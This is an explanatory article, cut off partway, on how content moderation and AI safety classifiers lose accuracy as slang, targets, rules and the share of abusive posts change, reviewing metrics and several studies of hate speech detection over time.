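# How content moderation and AI safety classifiers lose accuracy as language and abuse change

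## What do these classifiers do, and what does it mean for one to go stale?

Content moderation means checking what people post online against a platform's rules and acting on whatever breaks them. Large platforms receive far more material than people could read, so they use classifiers for the first check. A classifier is a model that gives a piece of content a score or label for a category such as hate speech, harassment or nudity. Engineers train a classifier on examples that people have labelled, adjusting it until its output matches those labels as closely as possible. Companies that run AI chatbots use the same technique to build safeguard classifiers, which check what users ask an AI model, or what the model answers, for harmful content such as help with a cyberattack.

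A classifier's training examples come from a particular period. The model stays fixed after training, while people continue to coin slang, pick new targets, rewrite rules and look for ways around the filter. Temporal decay is the loss of accuracy as the gap grows between a classifier's training data and the content it judges, and a classifier with enough of it is informally called stale. This can happen without a software fault. An old post would still get the same score as on launch day, but new posts, or the correct labels for them, differ from those in the training data.

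### From score to appeal

Suppose someone posts a Facebook comment comparing an ethnic group to vermin. A model predicts whether the comment is hate speech. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), a separate enforcement system then uses the prediction to delete the comment, demote it so fewer people see it, or send it to a human reviewer.

A moderation system acts on content when the classifier's score exceeds a threshold. The simplest system has one threshold and no human reviewers. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) analyses a version with two thresholds, which clears everything below the lower one, rejects everything above the upper one and sends the rest to reviewers. Widening the band between the thresholds improves accuracy but requires more human work, and in the paper's simulations the extra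 review eventually adds almost nothing. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, describes this hybrid along with a system where a moderator decides using the score as a guide, and another where a blog with limited resources lets the software delete everything above the threshold. The same score can therefore lead to deletion on one site and human review on another.

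If the vermin comment is queued for review, reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge look at it and can escalate it to specialists. Meta sometimes gives them extra context because, according to its *How review teams work*, a historical slur may be hate speech from one person and self-empowerment from another. The reviewers' decisions also become training data for the classifier. In March 2026, however, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* set out a phased move to "AI-first enforcement", in which people keep the most complex decisions and the final say on appeals against disabled accounts.

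If Meta removes the comment, its author can appeal and get a second review. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) argues that successful appeals are a poor estimate of how many errors a platform makes, because the people who appeal are not a fair sample of those whose posts were removed, but that they provide a good lower bound. Each reversal is an admission by the platform that it got a case wrong, so there must be at least as many wrongful removals as reversals. Appeals provide no such bound on the hateful comments a platform misses, because people whose comments stay up have no reason to appeal.

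*Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, from the AI company Anthropic, explains that classifiers run on every request to its Claude Opus 5 model. They check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger them. If the cybersecurity classifier flags a request, such as one for a working exploit for a software flaw, the system by default reruns it on an older, less capable model and notifies the user. If a classifier flags an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning, the system blocks it instead. A block can come before the answer starts or partway through it. A user who thinks the classifier was wrong can edit the message and retry, or send feedback.

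Other checks are slower and involve people. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, combines the refusals it trains into its models with separate safety classifiers and offline detection. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how trained staff read a flagged conversation in context and then dismiss it, escalate it or ban the account, after which the user can appeal. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* states that between January and June 2026 the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About one in ten appeals succeeded, but that isn't evidence that one in ten bans was wrong. The overturned bans equal about 0.4% of all bans, which is a rough minimum for the share that were wrong, since some appeals may concern earlier bans and not every ban starts from a classifier.

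### Counting the errors

If 1,000 of 100,000 posts break the rules, the prevalence, meaning the share of all content that violates the rules, is 1%. That is high for hate speech. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022 and estimated that 0.29% were hateful, averaged over eight languages. Suppose a classifier screens the 100,000 posts, catching 80% of the violating ones and wrongly flagging 1% of the acceptable ones.

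| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,790 | 98,210 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of violating content that the classifier catches, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. The false negative rate is the share it misses, the other 20%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable content that the classifier wrongly flags, 990 of 99,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged content that does violate the rules, 800 of 1,790, or 45%. Precision is this low despite a false positive rate of only 1% because acceptable posts outnumber violating ones by 99 to 1.

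Researchers often combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean, calculated as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). This classifier's F1 is 0.57. Macro F1 averages the F1 of each class, and it makes the classifier look better, at 0.78, because the classifier scores 0.99 on acceptable posts, which are common and easy to classify. Accuracy is even more misleading, since the classifier gets 98.8% of posts right, while a program that flagged nothing would get 99%.

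Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. In the Twitter data, Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall in any of the eight languages. The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets, and about half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. This makes the scores useful for deciding what reviewers should read first. The best threshold depends on what happens to flagged content. Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022) argue in *No Time Like the Present* that high recall is worth many false alarms in newspaper comment sections if moderators check each flagged comment anyway. Anthropic made a similar choice for a model it considers riskier. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* calls the safeguards "intentionally broad" and advises professional biologists to use something else for now.

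Published precision figures can be much higher than 45%. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. But Meta's *Precision* defines the figure as a share of the content the company acted on, so it reflects reviewers' decisions as well as the models' outputs and does not measure the precision of a classifier's raw flags.

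Suppose the classifier goes stale and its recall falls from 80% to 65%, while its false positive rate stays at 1%. It now catches 650 violating posts and misses 350. If everything it catches is removed, users see 75% more violating posts than before. The review queue shrinks from 1,790 posts to 1,640, and the share of those posts that break the rules falls from 45% to 40%. Reviewers could mistake this for a slightly quieter week. Accuracy falls only from 98.8% to 98.7%.

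How bad the decline looks also depends on the denominator. The miss rate, which divides missed posts by all violating posts, rises from 20% to 35%. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a system for monitoring toxicity classifiers, divides missed posts by all posts, so the same decline appears as a rise from 0.2% to 0.35%. Meta publishes a prevalence figure, which is the share of content views, not posts, that showed violating material. It measures what enforcement failed to prevent, and a missed post adds more to it when more people see the post.

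### What drifts

Statisticians describe all of this with a joint distribution. Write x for a piece of content and y for the label it ought to receive. Then p(x, y) is the probability of meeting that content with that label, and Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, define drift between times t₀ and t₁ as any difference between the two joint distributions:

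p_t₀(x, y) ≠ p_t₁(x, y) for some x.

The joint distribution factors in two ways, as p(x) · p(y|x) and as p(y) · p(x|y), and it helps to ask which factor moved.

Input drift is a change in p(x), the distribution of incoming content. In the German newspaper comments that Justen and colleagues studied, the word "corona" appeared 123 times in January and February 2020 and 3,019 times in the next two months. Such a change can leave a classifier with unfamiliar text even if the moderators' idea of an abusive comment stays the same.

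A change in p(y) is a change in prevalence. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of Facebook views that showed violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta puts down to events in the world. (The figure counts views after enforcement, so it is only a proxy for p(y).)

A change in p(y|x) means that the same content should now receive a different label. This is called label drift when the cause is a change in rules or social norms, such as a newspaper's managers raising the bar for rejecting a comment. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the prevalence of violent and graphic content went up, which the company attributes largely to new reviewer training and workflows that affected how reviewers labelled the samples. Within a year, the same metric had also risen because of a change in what people posted.

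The categories overlap. If every text has one settled label, a rise in the share of violating posts also changes p(x) but not p(y|x), so it counts as both a prevalence shift and an input shift, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains. The terminology is also inconsistent. Gama and colleagues call a change in p(y|x) "real" drift and a change in p(x) "virtual" drift, but they list several competing meanings of "virtual". Many machine-learning papers call a change in p(y) "label shift", which is easily confused with label drift. In practice, anyone can observe p(x) by looking at incoming posts, but a change in p(y|x) can leave the posts looking the same and can be detected only when someone labels them again.

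Prevalence needs separate treatment because it moves the usual metrics even when the classifier behaves exactly as it did. Let r be recall, f the false positive rate, and k the number of acceptable posts for every violating one, so that k = (1 − p(y)) / p(y), with y here standing for "violating". Counting per violating post, the classifier catches r, misses 1 − r and wrongly flags fk. It follows that

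precision = r / (r + fk)

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + fk).

Even when r and f stay fixed, both numbers fall as violations become rarer, because k grows. The table applies the formulas to 100,000 posts, with a false positive rate of 1% throughout.

| Case | Prevalence | Recall | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 1% | 80% | 200 | 990 | 45% | 0.57 |
| Recall falls | 1% | 65% | 350 | 990 | 40% | 0.49 |
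| Violations halve | 0.5% | 80% | 100 | 995 | 29% | 0.42 |
| Recall falls, violations double | 2% | 65% | 700 | 980 | 57% | 0.61 |
| Balanced test set | 50% | 80% | 10,000 | 500 | 99% | 0.88 |

Halving the number of violations lowers F1 more than losing 15 points of recall does, even though the classifier itself hasn't changed. A drop in prevalence from 1% to about 0.69% would be enough to lower F1 to 0.49, the same as the stale classifier's. The fourth row is more worrying because the classifier has gone stale, yet its F1 is higher than at launch. Comparing F1 across months is therefore safe only when prevalence stays the same or the evaluator corrects for it. The last row matters for reading research papers because many of them balance their classes. Justen and colleagues did this with newspaper comments, about 6.5% of which the newspaper had rejected. An F1 from a balanced test is a poor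 guide to the F1 a moderation desk would get.

A pure change in prevalence can be corrected with arithmetic. If the new prevalence is known and p(x|y) has stayed the same, Bayes' theorem converts the old probabilities into new ones, which *Shift Happens* (2021) calls prior probability adjustment. For example, a post that had a 50% chance of violating the rules when prevalence was 1% has about a 33% chance when prevalence is 0.5%. No such formula exists for a change in the relation between content and label, because nobody knows in advance how the relation has changed.

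Drift can also be deliberate or unintended, and fast or slow. Organic drift happens without any intention to defeat a classifier, like the pandemic vocabulary in the German comments. Adversarial drift comes from people trying to avoid detection, for example by respelling a slur. Gradual drift builds up over months as topics and slang change. Abrupt drift happens all at once, when an event such as a pandemic occurs or a new rule takes effect overnight.

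## How much accuracy do hate speech and toxicity classifiers lose over time?

Published estimates of the loss range from less than one point of F1 (0.01) to about 30 points. Some of that variation comes from real differences between datasets, such as whether a major news event happened during the test period. Much of the rest comes from how researchers set up the comparison. A fall in the prevalence of hateful or toxic content can account for all of one widely cited loss.

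### Random splits, chronological splits and grids

In a random split, researchers shuffle their labelled posts, train on most of them and test on the rest, so the training and test data come from the same months. A deployed classifier, however, judges only posts written after its training data. In a chronological split, researchers imitate deployment by training on earlier posts and testing on later ones, but this is still not the norm. According to *Before the Outrage* (2025), a survey of research on predicting antisocial behaviour online, most researchers train and test on static datasets.

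The simplest estimate of temporal decay is the difference between a classifier's scores on the two splits, but the splits usually have different test sets, and one may be harder. A better design keeps the test set fixed and varies only the training data. Researchers train one classifier on old posts and a second, the control, on an equal number of posts that include some from the test period. They then test both on the same later posts, so any difference in their scores must come from the training data.

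Even this gap doesn't show whether the old classifier is worse than it used to be. In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) separate two effects that earlier work had conflated: deterioration, where a fixed model's score falls over time, and adaptation, where a model retrained on newer data beats the old one. A test on a single future period can show only adaptation, because it gives one score for the old model and no earlier score to compare it with.

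To see both effects, they trained a model on each period and tested it on every later one. The table shows RoBERTa's F1 scores, in points, for finding names of people, places and organisations in tweets. RoBERTa is a language model pre-trained on a large body of general text.

| Test year | Trained on 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 67.5 | | | | |
| 2016 | 69.4 | 72.0 | | | |
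| 2017 | 68.3 | 70.5 | 70.3 | | |
| 2018 | 67.8 | 68.3 | 69.3 | 68.6 | |
| 2019 | 77.8 | 78.3 | 78.9 | 78.3 | 80.0 |

The model trained on 2014 data did not deteriorate. The first column shows that it scored ten points higher on tweets from 2019 than on tweets from 2015. Retraining still helped, because the bottom row shows the model trained on 2018 data scoring 2.2 points above the 2014 model, but that gap could be mistaken for decay if seen without the first column.

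Agarwal and Nenkova reduce each grid to averages. Write M(i, j) for the score of a model trained on period i and tested on period j. Then

deterioration score = mean of M(i, j) − M(i, i+1), over all j later than i+1

adaptation score = mean of M(i, j) − M(1, j), over all i later than 1.

A negative deterioration score means that models got worse. The grid above has a deterioration score of +3.2 and an adaptation score of +1.4. When RoBERTa sorted *New York Times* articles by section, the scores were −3.7 and +5.8, so the models did deteriorate on that task. Pre-training also made a difference. Networks that began with random word representations and learned only from the labelled data deteriorated significantly on three of the study's four tasks. None of the four was hate speech detection, but the result is a reason for caution about older hate speech studies, many of which used classifiers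 without pre-training.

Comparing scores down a column can also mislead, because each test period contains different posts. A score could be lower because the posts are harder to classify or because a smaller share of them are abusive. In *Improving the Evaluation and Effectiveness of Hate Speech Detection Models*, Röttger (2023) treats macro F1 as comparable between models on the same test set but not between test sets, and therefore reports each score relative to a control. The model also has to stay the same throughout, which is hard to guarantee for a commercial service. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites evidence that scores from Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service from Google's parent company, vary between evaluation periods.

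### Yahoo comments and Italian tweets

Nobata, Tetreault and colleagues at Yahoo (2016) describe *Abusive Language Detection in Online User Content* as the first longitudinal study of abusive language detection. They split a year of comments from Yahoo Finance and Yahoo News into consecutive slices of 20,000 and compared three classifiers on each slice. They trained the first only once, on a separate, much larger dataset. For each new slice, they retrained the second on just the preceding slice and the third on all previous slices.

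The third classifier did best on both sites, beating the fixed one by about 5% in F-score on the final slice. On News, even the classifier trained on a single slice came within roughly 5% of the fixed one, but on Finance it was 10–15% behind the others. These are adaptation results in the sense above. Recent comments were more useful than a larger set of other comments, but that doesn't establish that the fixed classifier was getting worse. Nobata and colleagues also describe the trends over time as jagged.

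*Time of Your Hate* (Florio, Basile and colleagues, 2020) measured the losses that later papers cite. It studied the classifier behind "Contro l'odio", a service that monitors hate speech against immigrants on Italian Twitter. Florio and colleagues trained two classifiers on about 11,000 tweets from 2015 to 2017: an Italian version of BERT, Google's pre-trained language model, and a support vector machine (SVM), an older technique that draws a boundary between two classes of text. They tested both on samples of about 2,000 tweets a month from September 2018 to February 2019. BERT's F1 on the hateful class fell by 0.227, from 0.557 to 0.330, and the SVM's fell by 0.284. Justen and colleagues wrote that a drop of this size would severely damage the usefulness of such a system. *HALTT* (2026), a project to build a dictionary of hateful words and their changing senses, cites the study as evidence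 of sharp drops in performance.

But the share of hateful tweets in the test sets also fell, from 32.5% to 8.6%, which by itself lowers F1. The table shows the first and last months. The false positive rates are not in the paper but can be calculated from its precision, recall and prevalence figures.

| Classifier and month | Hateful tweets | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
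| BERT, September | 32.5% | 54% | 17% | 60% | 0.557 |
| BERT, February | 8.6% | 71% | 24% | 22% | 0.330 |
| SVM, September | 32.5% | 60% | 30% | 49% | 0.540 |
| SVM, February | 8.6% | 69% | 35% | 16% | 0.256 |

If the two classifiers had kept their September error rates on February's mix of tweets, the F1 formula from the previous section would give about 0.32 for BERT and 0.25 for the SVM. These are almost the same as their actual February scores, so the change in prevalence is enough to produce the whole loss. By February the classifiers were also flagging a larger share of both hateful and acceptable tweets, but these two changes roughly cancel out in F1. They therefore missed a smaller share of hate speech than in September, whereas a classifier that had become outdated would normally miss more.

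Florio and colleagues say the lower rate of hateful tweets probably also affected the results for the last two months. They suspect that labelling errors partly explain the lower rate, because the examples in the annotators' guidelines came from earlier years and may not have fitted the newer tweets well. The test tweets were also longer than the training tweets, averaging 38 words rather than 24, because only the training tweets were cut off at 140 characters.

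The paper also compares two training sets on the same test tweets, which gives better evidence of ageing. On the February sample, BERT scored a macro F1 of 0.587 when trained on the 2015–2017 data and 0.679 when trained on a similar number of tweets from the preceding five months. Prevalence can't explain that nine-point gap. But the newer training tweets also matched the test tweets in length and annotation procedure, so the age of the data may account for only part of the gap.

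### A German newspaper before and during the pandemic

Justen and colleagues studied 256,173 comments by a newspaper's readers from November 2018 to June 2020, and reserved comments from the last eight months for testing. They trained one classifier only on comments posted before the test period, and a control on an equal number of comments spread over all 20 months. Over the whole test period, the first classifier had an F1 of 0.590 and the control 0.632, so a random split would have overestimated the F1 the newspaper would get in practice by about four points.

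The monthly scores are more informative than the average.

| Month | F1, older data only | F1, control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 | 0.038 |
| December | 0.621 | 0.672 | 0.051 |
| January 2020 | 0.641 | 0.651 | 0.010 |
| February | 0.593 | 0.636 | 0.043 |
| March | 0.525 | 0.642 | 0.117 |
| April | 0.532 | 0.617 | 0.085 |
| May | 0.537 | 0.624 | 0.087 |
| June | 0.473 | 0.572 | 0.099 |

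In January the two classifiers performed almost equally well. By March, when the pandemic dominated the comments, the gap between them was nearly 12 points, and it then stayed at about nine or ten. Because most of the loss came in one step, a newspaper that measured decay up to January and extrapolated in a straight line would have badly underestimated the later loss.

From January to June, the older classifier's F1 fell by 0.168. The F1 of the control, whose training data included pandemic comments, fell by 0.079, nearly half as much. Justen and colleagues suggest that the control was also partly out of date, as only 32.7% of its training comments came from the test period.

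The class mix may be another reason. The researchers balanced accepted and rejected comments over the dataset as a whole, so the balance may vary by month. In June the older classifier had a precision of 0.604, a recall of 0.605 and an F1 of 0.473. For a single class, F1 always lies between precision and recall, so these figures must be averages over the two classes. If both classes count equally in the average, recall doesn't depend on the class mix. The control's recall was about the same in January and June (0.659 and 0.666), while the older classifier's fell from 0.655 to 0.605. The loss from ageing would then be about five or six points, a third of the loss measured by F1.

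This classifier was also especially vulnerable to new vocabulary. It represented each comment by the 3,000 most frequent words and word pairs and had no pre-training, so it could not relate an unfamiliar word to a familiar one.

In a second experiment, Justen and colleagues divided the 20 months into five four-month periods and took 5,007 comments from each. They trained a classifier on each period and tested it on all the others. Classifiers lost up to 0.31 in F1 on later comments, but little or nothing on earlier ones. The researchers suggest that later news coverage builds on older stories, so newer comments still contain much of the old vocabulary, while older comments can't contain words for things that hadn't happened yet.

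The pandemic chunk came last, however, so only classifiers trained on earlier data could be tested on it, and any loss from judging pandemic comments could appear only in tests on later data. Röttger found the same asymmetry in data that mostly avoids this problem, 36 months of Reddit comments ending in February 2020. Models had to guess which of five political forums a comment came from. Those trained on a single month beat a control trained on all 36 months by 5.1% on comments from that month and by 1.1% on comments from the next. They generally did worse than the control on more distant months, and did worse on future comments than on past ones. This task depends heavily on topics and names, so the result is only suggestive for hate speech.

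### Five datasets and one television show

The studies so far each cover one language. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2023) compared random and chronological splits on five datasets in four languages. It kept the proportion of abusive posts the same in every training and test set, so a change in prevalence can't explain the differences in scores, as it might in the Italian result. The macro F1 scores below, in points, are for RoBERTa on the English datasets and versions of BERT on the others.

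| Dataset | Time span | Random split | Chronological split | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tweets, sexism and racism | 33 months | 83.3 | 66.3 | 16.9 |
| Italian tweets, hate speech | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 | 9.7 |
| Spanish tweets, hate speech | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 | 0.8 |
| Chinese posts, sexism | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 | 0.7 |
| English tweets, abuse and hate | 10 days | 88.5 | 88.0 | 0.5 |

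The losses are larger for the datasets that span two or three years than for those that span ten days or ten months, as expected if classifiers lose accuracy over time. But the Chinese posts cover by far the longest period and show almost no loss, so something other than the length of time must matter.

Jin and colleagues traced the difference to how the posts were collected. The Chinese dataset came from searches for general terms such as "feminism" and "gender discrimination", and its abusive posts used similar vocabulary from year to year. The 33-month English dataset, which Waseem and Hovy published in 2016, came partly from searches for *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian television cooking competition. Tweets about the show cluster late in the dataset, so after a chronological split, most of the abusive tweets in the test set were about the show and its contestants, which rarely appeared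 in the training data. The classifier often labelled insults against a contestant named Kat as harmless, and did better when a tweet also contained a word such as "girls".

The largest loss in the table depends heavily on one television programme, so it isn't a general estimate of what English-language classifiers lose in 33 months. It still matters, because online abuse moves from one target to the next, and a classifier that can't recognise an insult without knowing the name in it has a real weakness. The researchers also removed topic-related words from the tweets and tested a version of RoBERTa with extra training on hate speech data. The loss shrank from 12.9 points to 9.7, so deleting the obvious names and hashtags didn't make the two periods alike.

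That experiment also included a check on whether the two test sets were equally difficult. OpenAssistant, a 30-billion-parameter chatbot model that received only an instruction and no training on the dataset, scored 7.2 points higher on the chronological test set than on the random one. The later tweets contained more swearing, which may have made their abuse easier to spot. Since the chronological test set was easier for OpenAssistant, the trained classifiers' losses may be underestimates.

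Where classifiers lost accuracy, it was mostly because they missed more abuse. On the same English dataset, the recall of the RoBERTa model with extra hate speech training fell from 84% to 40% on abusive tweets, while its precision rose from 83% to 88%. Someone reviewing only the flagged tweets would have thought the classifier was improving. Recall also fell by 19 percentage points on the Italian data and 13 on the Spanish data. Macro F1 hardly changed in Spanish because precision on hateful tweets rose by 18 percentage points. A small loss in F1 can therefore hide a shift from false alarms to missed abuse, which would matter a good deal to the people receiving it.

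In *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024) tested ten language models on hate speech detection and four other Twitter tasks. They compared training on earlier tweets with training on an equally large set that included some from the test period. Both versions were tested on the same tweets, which avoids the problem of unequal test sets. With only earlier tweets to train on, hate speech detection lost the most, 4.5 points on average. Recognising names lost 2.4 points, working out what a name refers to lost 1.7, topic classification lost 0.8, and sentiment classification lost nothing.

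Ushio and Camacho-Collados interpret their results as showing that decay affects tasks that depend on particular people and events. A reader can usually tell that a tweet is happy without knowing whom it is about. This pattern makes sense, and it agrees with Agarwal and Nenkova's finding that sentiment models held up well on product reviews. But the evidence about hate speech is very narrow. It again comes from the Waseem and Hovy tweets, with a test period of ten days in March 2015, and the paper's examples of tweets that every model got wrong without recent data are about *My Kitchen Rules*. The two studies therefore don't independently confirm each other.

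The proportion of hateful tweets also differed between the two training sets. When the researchers equalised it, the average benefit of recent data fell from 5.2% to 3.1%, and the benefit disappeared for two of the ten models.

### What else changes with the date

In a chronological split, the test set differs from the training set in its authors as well as its dates. If one prolific user wrote many of the abusive posts in a dataset, a random split will put some in the training set and some in the test set, and the classifier can score well by learning that person's favourite phrases and targets. A chronological split removes this advantage when the user stops posting or a new one arrives, and the resulting drop in score looks like temporal decay. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to hold out authors as well as dates, which none of the designs described above does. The German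 newspaper data doesn't record who wrote each comment, but the list of newly frequent words that Justen and colleagues compiled appears to include usernames, so some of the apparent change in vocabulary may only reflect the arrival of new users.

Hate speech is rare, which makes these problems harder to fix. At the 0.29% prevalence that Tonneau and colleagues measured on Twitter, a random sample of 2,000 tweets would contain about six hateful ones, far too few for a monthly score. Röttger ran into this problem even on Gab, a social network popular with the far right. The labelled data had 1,941 posts for each of ten months, and about 8.6% were hateful, which left roughly 167 a month to divide between training and testing. The results were too unstable to use, so the experiment moved to political forums on Reddit. Most researchers instead use keyword searches to find more hateful posts. This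 makes measurement practical, but it also affects the results, because keywords are tied to a particular time, as the cooking programme shows.

Tests of newer models haven't settled how much accuracy classifiers lose over time. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models year by year. F1 on hateful posts mostly fell between 2017 and 2022, while F1 on non-hateful posts mostly rose. A declining share of hateful posts would also produce this pattern.

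Classifiers can also do worse on text older than their training data. For the Persian dataset *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) had three native speakers label 1,000 tweets from each year between 2013 and 2022. A classifier based on Meta's Llama 3 language model, whose Persian training data dates from 2020 to early 2023, reached an F1 of 79% overall but did worse on the earlier years. Over a decade, old slang and forgotten political allusions can apparently become as unfamiliar to a classifier as new ones. The 79% doesn't predict performance on live traffic, because the sampling favoured hateful and borderline tweets. The weakness on older tweets would still matter to a platform that ran a new classifier over its archive.

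## Why do new words and new meanings mislead a trained model?

A classifier learns which words tend to appear in abusive posts. When usage changes, it tends to score new insults too low and harmless uses of old insults too high. Large language models cover many more words and use context better, but they can still misclassify a term that became an insult after their training data ended.

### How a word changes the score

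The simplest classifiers give every word a weight. To score a comment, the classifier adds the weights of its words and a constant b, then uses the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) to turn the total, s, into a probability that the comment is abusive. During training, a word that appears mostly in abusive comments gets a positive weight, and one that appears mostly in acceptable comments gets a negative weight.

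Suppose b is −2, "you" has a weight of 0.3, and "idiot" has a weight of 3. "Gammon", a kind of ham, has a weight of −1 because it appeared only in comments about food. "Simp", an insult for a man who seems too eager to please women, never appeared in the training data. These numbers are invented, but such a classifier uses the same arithmetic.

| Comment | Score | Probability of abuse |
|---|---|---|
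| "you idiot" | 1.3 | 79% |
| "you simp" | −1.7 | 15% |
| "you gammon" | −2.7 | 6% |
| "I'm an idiot" | 1.0 | 73% |

The classifier misses "you simp" because an unknown word adds nothing to the score. It does even worse on "you gammon", which in Britain became an insult for a certain type of Brexit supporter, because its outdated evidence about the word makes the comment look harmless. It wrongly flags the last comment because "idiot" carries the same weight whoever the speaker is talking about.

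Language models such as BERT split text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of common words and word fragments, so they can represent any word, including unfamiliar ones. This works well for "doomscrolling", whose parts are good clues to its meaning. An invented insult may instead break into fragments of two or three letters that also occur in hundreds of unrelated words and so give little clue to its meaning. Some people coin terms to get past filters, but ordinary slang can cause the same problem.

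These models also represent a word differently depending on the words around it, so "gammon" has different representations in "a slice of gammon" and "some angry gammon on TV". This helps if the insult appeared in the training data or if the rest of the sentence is hostile. In a short comment with no other clues, the model relies on the associations it learned in training. Di Bonaventura and colleagues call excessive reliance on such associations "lexical overfit" and use "gammon" as their example.

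### Words that became insults

In *Leveraging time-dependent lexical features for offensive language detection*, McGillivray, Alahapperuma and colleagues (2022) tried to correct for changes in meaning without labelling any new data. They had 13,240 labelled tweets from late 2018 and 2019 and wanted to classify tweets from 2020. To find words whose meaning had changed, they took unlabelled tweets from 2019 and 2020 and computed a vector for each word in each year from the words that appeared near it. They then aligned the two sets of vectors and measured the distance between each word's 2019 and 2020 vectors. A large distance suggests that people had started using the word in different contexts.

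A word can change its meaning without becoming offensive, so the researchers also measured whether it was appearing in more negative tweets. If n is the share of tweets containing the word that have a negative sentiment, then

polarity change = (n₂₀₂₀ − n₂₀₁₉) / n₂₀₁₉.

For example, a word whose negative share rose from 20% to 30% has a polarity change of 0.5. If its vector moved by 0.6, the product is 0.3. One input to the classifier, an SVM, was the highest such product among the words in each tweet.

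The new inputs raised macro F1 from 0.90 to 0.91, the same score as a version trained on millions of tweets from 2020. McGillivray and colleagues conclude that a classifier can cope with language change without recent labelled data. But the gain is small, and some of it may come from another input they added at the same time, the average length of the offensive words in a tweet, which is unrelated to change over time.

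The two methods reached equal F1 scores but reduced different errors. Adding information about changing meanings reduced false alarms, raising precision on offensive tweets from 79% to 82% while recall stayed at 93%. Training on the 2020 tweets helped the classifier catch more offensive tweets, raising recall from 93% to 98% while precision stayed at 79%.

To check the method, McGillivray and colleagues compiled a list of 21 words that people used offensively more often in their 2020 sample than in their 2019 sample, including "karen", "simp", "snowflake", "beta" and "gammon". They also looked for words that had lost an offensive meaning, but their published list contains only gains. Some increases were large, such as that of "simp", which went from 5 occurrences to 67 in a sample only 1.6 times as big. "Gammon" went from 4 to 6, which is no increase relative to the size of the sample, so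 the evidence for it has to come from how people used the word in those few examples.

Most of these insults existed before 2020. The dictionaries that the researchers consulted date the offensive sense of "beta" to 1990 and of "snowflake" to 2015, and date only two of the 21 words, "karen" and "cap" (a lie), to 2020. The change within a year was mainly in how often people used existing insults. This shift still matters for a classifier, because a sense that is rare in the training data has little effect on a word's weight. It also makes such words hard to find automatically. Their average change score was 0.60, against 0.49 for other words, so many harmless words must have changed just as much.

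Most of the remaining errors had a different cause. Two annotators sorted the classifier's 297 mistakes by cause and agreed on 178. Of these, 96 were harmless tweets containing a word that can be offensive, and 18 were false alarms about people insulting themselves. Only 20 were offensive tweets whose offensive word was missing from the classifier's word list. Over a gap of about a year, this classifier had much more trouble with ambiguous familiar words than with new ones. It relied heavily on word lists, though, and a model that uses context better should produce fewer of these false alarms.

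### The old meaning usually survives

"Snowflake" still means a piece of snow, but it has also become a derogatory word for a person. *HALTT* collects 19 English words with this history, including "pansy", "curry", "ratchet" and "shill". It compares American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 with online posts from 2001 to 2024, many of them from extremist forums. Dictionary entries for the 19 words list 73 neutral senses and 44 derogatory ones. Engineers can't solve this by giving each word a new weight, because no single weight is right for both kinds of sense. A classifier has to work out from the context which sense the writer intended.

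The researchers began with 21,263 words from nine existing lists of offensive language. They kept words that had both a neutral and a derogatory dictionary sense and that appeared in both collections of text. They asked two of Google's Gemini models to judge each remaining word twice, once as a linguist from the early twentieth century and once as a present-day specialist in online abuse. A word judged offensive in one role and acceptable in the other counted as a possible shift. Manual checks reduced the 23 candidates to 19.

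This procedure found clear examples, but it can't show how common such shifts are. Two runs of the same model typically shared about 20% of the words they selected, and runs of different models shared about 5%. The researchers therefore pooled ten runs of each model and kept the words that both models had found. Five of the final 19 words, including "karen" and "snowflake", were examples they had picked in advance to test the procedure.

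All 19 words moved from neutral to derogatory. *HALTT* attributes this to its sources, because newspapers rarely printed slurs and so contain little record of words that used to be offensive and no longer are. Words also move in the other direction when people reclaim a slur that others used against them, and a classifier trained on hostile uses will tend to flag the people it should protect. The word lists in *HALTT* and the list of 21 words above don't show how often this happens. *HALTT* also didn't test any classifiers, but a team could use its pairs of senses to check that a system flags a word when it is an insult and not when it has its neutral meaning.

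### Do large language models escape?

A large language model is trained on far more text than any labelled dataset contains, including dictionaries, forum arguments about slang and explanations of memes, so it should recognise many insults that no annotator labelled. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested this with 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, several smaller open models, and two moderation services, OpenAI's Moderation API and Perspective API. The models that accept instructions had to answer "respectful" or "toxic" and were given no examples.

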